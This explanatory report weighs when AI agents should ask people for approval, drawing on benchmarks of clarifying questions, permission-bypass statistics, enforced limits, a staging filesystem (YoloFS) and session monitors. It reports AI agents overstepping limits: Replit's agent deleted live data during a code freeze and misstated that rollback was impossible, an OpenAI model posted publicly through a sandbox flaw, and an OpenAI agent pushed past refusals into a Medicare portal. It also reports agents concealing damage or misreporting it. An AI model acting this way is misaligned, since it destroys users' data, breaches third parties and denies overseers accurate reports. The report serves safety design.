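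Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 calls takes two irreversible actions on average. If each answer takes ten minutes, asking before those two adds 20 minutes, while asking before every call adds almost 42 hours. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can undo many changes, so the share of irreversible calls is probably higher for agents that manage live servers. Some of the calls may also have been tests with no real consequences.

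### Turning the checks off

Users who find the stops too disruptive can remove them, for example by writing broad allow rules. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written such rules by June 2026, and Anthropic reports that the share of users with a shell allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

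The 62% includes both users who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and users who turned off nearly every check, so the quarter of sessions that began in bypass mode is clearer evidence. Asking about everything can protect less than asking about a few things if it drives people to stop the agent from asking at all.

According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were starting to bypass the checks. The classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

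Removing the waits should let people finish more work, and some companies now depend on that. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has agents run research overnight in auto mode and return proposed code changes by morning. Anthropic claims that, among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison.

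Self-selection could produce such a difference even if auto mode had no effect. In this invented example, heavy users ship 20 pull requests a month and light users ship 10, whichever mode they use:

| | Auto mode users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are heavy users | 50% | 20% |
| Average pull requests a month | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 |

Auto mode users may well ship 25% more pull requests only because more of them are heavy users. People had to switch auto mode on themselves, and those who run agents all day had the most to gain from it. Pull request counts also measure quantity, so an agent that splits one change into three raises the count without producing anything more useful.

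Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, so a better comparison is now possible. Researchers could study people who switched modes only because the default changed, or randomly assign the default to teams. Auto mode seems likely to bring a real gain on long jobs, where an unanswered request can waste hours, but the size of that gain is uncertain.

### What a good answer adds

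Some stops make the result better, because the person knows something the agent doesn't. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured this with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. They had a model rewrite each one as a vague summary and compared coding agents in three settings:

- Full: the agent gets the original report.
- Hidden: the agent gets only the summary and doesn't ask questions.
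- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and has to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who has the original report.

Asking improved every model's results, with relative gains of up to 74% over the hidden setting. At a 74% gain, an agent that solved 20 of 100 vague tasks without asking would solve about 35 by asking. When it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got when given the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

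Asking questions improved results but didn't reduce the work. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task but obtained roughly as much information as Claude Sonnet 4 did with four. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there.

Wang and colleagues cite the 74% to argue for keeping people involved in agents' security decisions. It does show that missing information matters, but it comes from a simulated user who had the full report and always replied. The agents were also told that the user had hidden details and that they should ask. A busy owner may answer late or not know, so the result is closer to a measure of how much good answers help than of how much asking helps in practice.

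Microsoft's agent system, described in *Magentic-UI* (2025), showed a similarly large improvement. On 162 tasks from GAIA, a test of general research and web skills, it completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for solving each task. It asked that user for help in only 10% of tasks, about 1.1 times in each of those. With a simulated user that was a stronger model but didn't have the plan, it completed 42.6%.

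The experiment measures several kinds of help together, so the agent's questions, one in every ten tasks, may account for only a small part of the gain of more than 20 points. The simulated user also improved the agent's plan before the agent started, and supplied a final answer when the agent gave none. With the human-written plan, the user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks.

In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for about an hour each. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and six thought it unnecessary to approve adding items to a shopping cart. Two preferred to get several questions at once. The group was small, but participants wanted more of the questions that would improve the result and fewer about low-risk steps.

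### Whether agents know when to ask

To get these benefits without constant interruptions, an agent has to recognize when it is missing something. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving agents either the full report or the vague summary and letting them decide whether to ask. They varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions:

| Model | Encouragement | Failed to ask when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
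|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions improved Claude Sonnet 4's judgment, but it made Llama ask almost every time. Qwen never asked. An instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" therefore works only if the model can detect what is unclear.

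In that test, the details were missing from the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, presents a harder test in which most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. It adds three to five gaps to each of 300 coding and database tasks, such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two contradictory instructions. A request might ask for "quick pit stops" without stating how short a stop has to be. The agent has a tool for asking a simulated person, who gives the missing fact only if the question is about one of the planted gaps.

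Each agent had three attempts at a task, and one success was enough. On the 150 database tasks, the results were:

| Model | Solved with all facts provided | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions about a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
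| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The scores are low partly because the agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Trinh and colleagues also rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. Agents can more often complete ordinary tasks without asking, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how often failing to ask makes them fail.

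They combine the last two columns of the table into one score, Ask-F1, to penalize agents that ask about everything:

```
Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent resolves by asking. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives it a score of about 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks and 29.9% on the coding tasks.

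GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model got better at asking questions and at solving tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about recognizing gaps.

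Newer tests suggest the problem persists. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on ambiguous tasks in which they should have asked a question before changing anything. They made a change first in 38.8% of 495 runs. Some models also asked when they didn't need to. On unambiguous tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 17.3% of runs by ending with a question and changing nothing, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

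*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different simulated users. On information-finding tasks, two of the strongest current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked a clarifying question in 23.0% and 11.8% of runs, respectively. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

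Even when an agent asked about an omitted requirement on an information task, the final result met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. This was partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Real users also misremember and change their minds, though probably not in the same way.

Agents can also fail to ask for help when an obstacle blocks them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents a tool for handing a problem to a person. One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, used it in only 19.7% of runs with a persistent obstacle, and usually finished without verifying its work. A remote agent that behaved like this at a login page might report the database move as finished without ever logging in.

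### When the answer arrives

An answer can come too late to help, even if the question was a good one. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at set points during the work, without waiting for the agent to ask. On one set of short tasks using software tools, success depended on both the timing and the kind of information:

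| When the agent gets the information | Unclear goal | Unspecified data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

As in HiL-Bench, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means after the first or second action. An answer about the goal helped a lot at that point but little by halfway, because by then the agent had already built on its own guess.

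Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data sources remains useful until about the midpoint. The evidence is thin, since the 36% result at that point is only three points above the result with no answer, a difference of about one of the 28 combinations of model and task. They also say that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results on code-repair tasks contradict this. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71% of those tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it.

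In 300 further sessions with simulated office tasks, the models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Questions about an unclear goal are not much use that late in a task.

Asking before doing anything doesn't work well either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks, without access to the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The agent has to explore enough to find what is missing, then ask before it bases further work on a guess.

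### Asking which server is "the old one"

The shop's agent can check which server the website uses before it asks about "the old one". *EgoUseBench* (2026) distinguishes runs by whether a reply settles what the user meant, the evidence settles it, or the agent chooses while it is unresolved. Here, the evidence only narrows the choice. The website uses db-1, so the owner probably wants to replace db-1, but the leftover server is older and the owner may want to stop paying for that one instead.

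If the agent deletes db-1 without asking, it may happen to be right, and a test that checked only the final state would count the lucky guess as a success. *EgoUseBench* avoids that mistake by examining what the agent had learned before it chose.

A useful question would give the owner the facts the agent has found and choices that lead to different actions:

```
I found two old database servers. The website currently uses
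db-1. The other is left over from an earlier move and may
hold the only copy of older orders.
```

Which should I shut down after the move?

[db-1]  [The leftover server]  [Both]  [Neither]
```

The agent should send this at about 16:45, once it has checked the servers and while the owner is still likely to answer. Gulati and colleagues offer a formula for how quickly such an answer loses its value:

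```
value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)
```

C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. None of the copying depends on which server the owner wants to delete, so C stays at zero and the answer keeps its full value while the copying runs. But the formula counts every action equally. If the agent runs forty copy commands and then deletes the wrong server, C is only 1/41, or about 2%, even though an answer can no longer bring the orders back. When an action is irreversible, the answer has to arrive before the agent takes it, even if little of the other work depends on that answer.

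If the owner chooses db-1 at 17:10, the question has not delayed the work, and the agent can ask for permission to delete that server once the copy is complete.

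## Enforced limits, undo and review after the fact

The shop's owner could write "ask me before you delete anything" in the agent's instructions, but this works only if the model follows the instruction each time it writes a tool call. The owner could also give the agent an account at the cloud provider that has no permission to delete servers. The provider would then reject any delete command the agent sends, and db-1 would stay until a person granted the missing permission.

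Instructions are still worth giving, but they can stop working partway through a job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, because harnesses shorten long conversations to make room. A better model alone can't fix this, since the instruction is no longer in its input.

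### Replit, GitHub and the Medicare portal

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had ordered a code freeze. The agent then deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the agent had disregarded eleven warnings in capital letters. The missing check was a separation between test and live data. SaaStr hadn't realized that the preview and development versions of its app used the same database as the live one.

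Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the two databases automatically "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Eleven warnings had already failed, and a twelfth might have failed too. With separate databases, the same mistake during development destroys only test data.

The second incident happened at OpenAI, during an evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had told its model to post results only internally, on Slack. The contest's rules ask for results on GitHub, and the model posted them there publicly. The sandbox meant to block outside access had a weakness. Earlier models had given up when they hit the same restriction, so OpenAI may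 have had little reason to suspect that the sandbox could fail.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A security flaw in the server caused the portal's access control to fail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

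An approval request might have saved SaaStr's records if someone had seen the exact database change before it ran. It would have added little in the GitHub and Medicare cases, where the actions were already prohibited but the software meant to block them had a flaw.

### Where the limit has to sit

A harness can hold only the calls that pass through it. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script that removes unused servers every night. The script later runs by itself, so the harness never sends the owner an approval request. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, therefore tells developers to build the approval into the program that carries out the action, and to make it stop if nobody is available to answer. The slides match the control to how far an effect reaches and whether anyone can reverse it:

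| Effect | Default control | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Automatic, with narrow credentials | Listing the servers |
| Local and reversible | Automatic, with a record of the changes | Editing the migration script |
| Shared and reversible | Notify people | Setting up the new server |
| Consequential outside the system | A person approves the exact action | Emailing customers about a closure |
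| Irreversible or destructive | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies | Deleting db-1 |

A one-person shop has no second approver. But a copy of db-1 that the agent can't delete would make the deletion more like a shared, reversible change, for which a notification may be enough.

### What can replace a prior question

Six measures can take the place of some approval requests:

| Measure | Harm it covers | Harm it leaves |
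|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files and networks outside it | Damage to files inside it; leaks through any permitted connection |
| Narrow permissions | Operations the agent has no authority to perform | Mistakes and misuse within that authority |
| Staged changes | Unwanted edits, before they take effect | Secrets already read; anything already sent |
| Snapshots and undo | Deleted or overwritten data | Leaked data, sent messages, most payments |
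| Live monitoring | Harm that builds up over many steps | Whatever happens before the monitor reacts |
| Review of finished work | Errors that someone can still repair | Everything irreversible |

A sandbox or a narrow permission prevents harm only while it stays in place, and users remove limits that obstruct their work. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

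Permissions that prevent one kind of harm may not prevent another. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the company's agent now reads live data through a read-only copy of the database. This lets it investigate a fault but not delete a customer's record. The agent can still read that record, however, so it could leak it.

Undo works best on data that nobody outside the company has received. A company can sometimes get a payment refunded, but only if the merchant or bank cooperates. It can email customers a correction, but that doesn't make them forget the first email. OpenAI closed its model's GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The company lost little in this case, but if the post had contained a password, OpenAI couldn't have taken that back either.

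An agent's action can harm someone who has no way to undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Restoring a snapshot of the user's own files would not have helped that customer. The directorate recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly when they involve other people or outside services.

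Restoring old data can erase newer data. If the shop restores Monday's database on Thursday, it loses the orders from the days between unless someone copies them across. Replit's *Data recovery* instructs users to type "restore" before a backup replaces the current data, so undoing a mistake can require confirmation too.

The agent's claims about what can be undone are also unreliable. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Owners should check the backup list themselves, and the agent should not be able to change it. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the usual version-control program, stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete along with the files.

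### What 290 reports show about file damage

Zhong and colleagues collected reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Agents had wiped drives, replaced source files with placeholders and sent out access keys.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

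Prompts might not have prevented the 80 cases. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a planted command, so many of those users might also have clicked "allow". Harness failures contributed to 218 reports and the model's own errors to 168, so most cases had more than one cause.

Among reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable and 31% was easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the unrecoverable share is probably lower in ordinary use. The reports also don't give the total number of sessions, so they can't show how often agents damage files.

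Agents seldom reported the damage. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% they gave a false account. So an owner who relies on the agent's final summary may miss the problem.

### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues propose moving control from the harness to the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their version, YoloFS, is based on what a command does to files, so it doesn't have to interpret the command's text. It combines three mechanisms:

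1. **Staging.** When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent works with the changed version. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent cannot do itself.
2. **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and gives the agent a list of files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
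3. **Permission by path.** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file in a protected location. The user can allow or deny that access once, or set a rule for the path. If no answer comes in time, YoloFS denies access.

Suppose the shop's agent installs a software package containing malicious code. Under ordinary approval, the owner sees a harmless-looking install command. With YoloFS, the install runs without approval, but when the code tries to read the owner's private login key, the owner gets a request naming that file. Any changes the code made to other files are only staged, so the agent or the owner can discard them.

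The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of these, a script copied a source folder to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behavior.

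The changes in those three tasks stayed staged, so the real files were intact. But no people took part, and a user who trusts the agent might accept the folder's deletion too. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a list of 300 changed files, one mistaken deletion would be harder to spot.

A second test used 112 routine file operations and counted how often the agent needed the user in order to continue:

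| | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |

Over 112 tasks, that is about 45 interactions with YoloFS and 101 without it. Codex needed as few as YoloFS, so YoloFS improves on Claude Code's command prompts but not on every existing design. The count also seems to leave out the final review, because the agent can make progress without it. A fairer measure of the user's effort would include the time spent reading the staged changes.

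YoloFS covers files on the machine where the agent runs. It doesn't cover a command to delete db-1, which goes over the network to the cloud provider and is carried out at once. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could offer the same protections, but each service would have to build them, and some have begun to. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include connected databases as well as code. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit apps, typically keeps up to seven days of history, and Replit can restore a database to any moment in that period.

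### Monitoring the work as it happens

After the GitHub post and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole. A check on single actions can miss a plan whose steps each look acceptable. In one session, such steps added up to an attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume the work if it was a false alarm.

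This replaces many routine questions with a few that have a specific reason behind them, though someone must still be there to answer.

OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no catch rate or false-positive rate. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before taking effect. The low rating seems to reflect that outcome more than the risk, since a monitor that reacts after a command has run could act too late if the command doesn't time out.

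### Finding the harm later

Reviewing finished work is effective when changes take effect only after the review, as with proposed code changes. When an agent acts on a live system, reviewers can only find harm that has already happened. In the file-damage reports where the user's awareness was known, about 10% of users noticed the harm only later, and another 8% had not noticed it at all.

The Medicare case shows how long discovery can take. Information Age reconstructed the dates from documents tabled in Australia's parliament:

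| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of what it describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. The agency's own systems had not detected it. The review allowed the government to fix the flaw and investigate, but the files had already been read. After documenting the incident, OpenAI took 29 days to notify the agency, a delay that better detection wouldn't have prevented.

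Undo also depends on finding the mistake in time. A database that keeps seven days of history can't recover from a deletion that a review uncovers 54 days later.

### Deleting db-1 after a week

With these measures, the shop could drop the approval request for deleting db-1. Once the website runs on the new server, the agent saves a snapshot of db-1's disk and switches the server off without deleting it. The owner gets a message with a button to keep the server. If the owner doesn't object within a week, the harness checks that nothing has started using db-1 again and deletes it. The snapshot remains for 90 days.

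Switching db-1 off first is a useful test. If some forgotten part of the website still needs it, that part will probably break within hours, and the owner can turn the server back on. The test is much weaker for the leftover server. Nobody may look for a three-year-old order until the next tax return, so a week without problems is hardly any evidence that the shop can do without that server.

The earlier invented figures, a 1% chance of a $10,000 mistake and $2 per question, show how much this matters. Keeping the server for seven more nights costs $35, and the snapshot is assumed to cost $5. If someone notices the mistake in time, recovery is assumed to be free:

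| Arrangement | Cost | Expected loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an owner who catches 90% of mistakes | $2 | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Ask an owner who catches 13.6% | $2 | $86.40 | $88.40 |
| Delay and snapshot; 95% of mistakes surface in time | $40 | $5.00 | $45.00 |
| Delay and snapshot; 10% surface in time | $40 | $90.00 | $130.00 |

For db-1, the delay is better than asking an inattentive owner but worse than asking an attentive one. For the leftover server, where mistakes are discovered late, the delay is worse than asking either kind of owner. The agent should ask about that server, or the shop should keep the server's data for years.

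The arrangement also works only if the agent's token gives it no access to backups or the deletion schedule. The snapshot is another copy of customers' names and addresses, which the shop has to protect for 90 days.

None of this gives the agent access to the cloud account, so the owner still has to log in at 16:40. If the provider requires a fresh login for deletions, the owner will get another prompt a week later, and a credential prompt will have replaced the approval request. If the provider lets customers schedule deletions, the owner can avoid the second prompt by scheduling db-1's deletion while logged in after the switch, and can cancel it if anything breaks.
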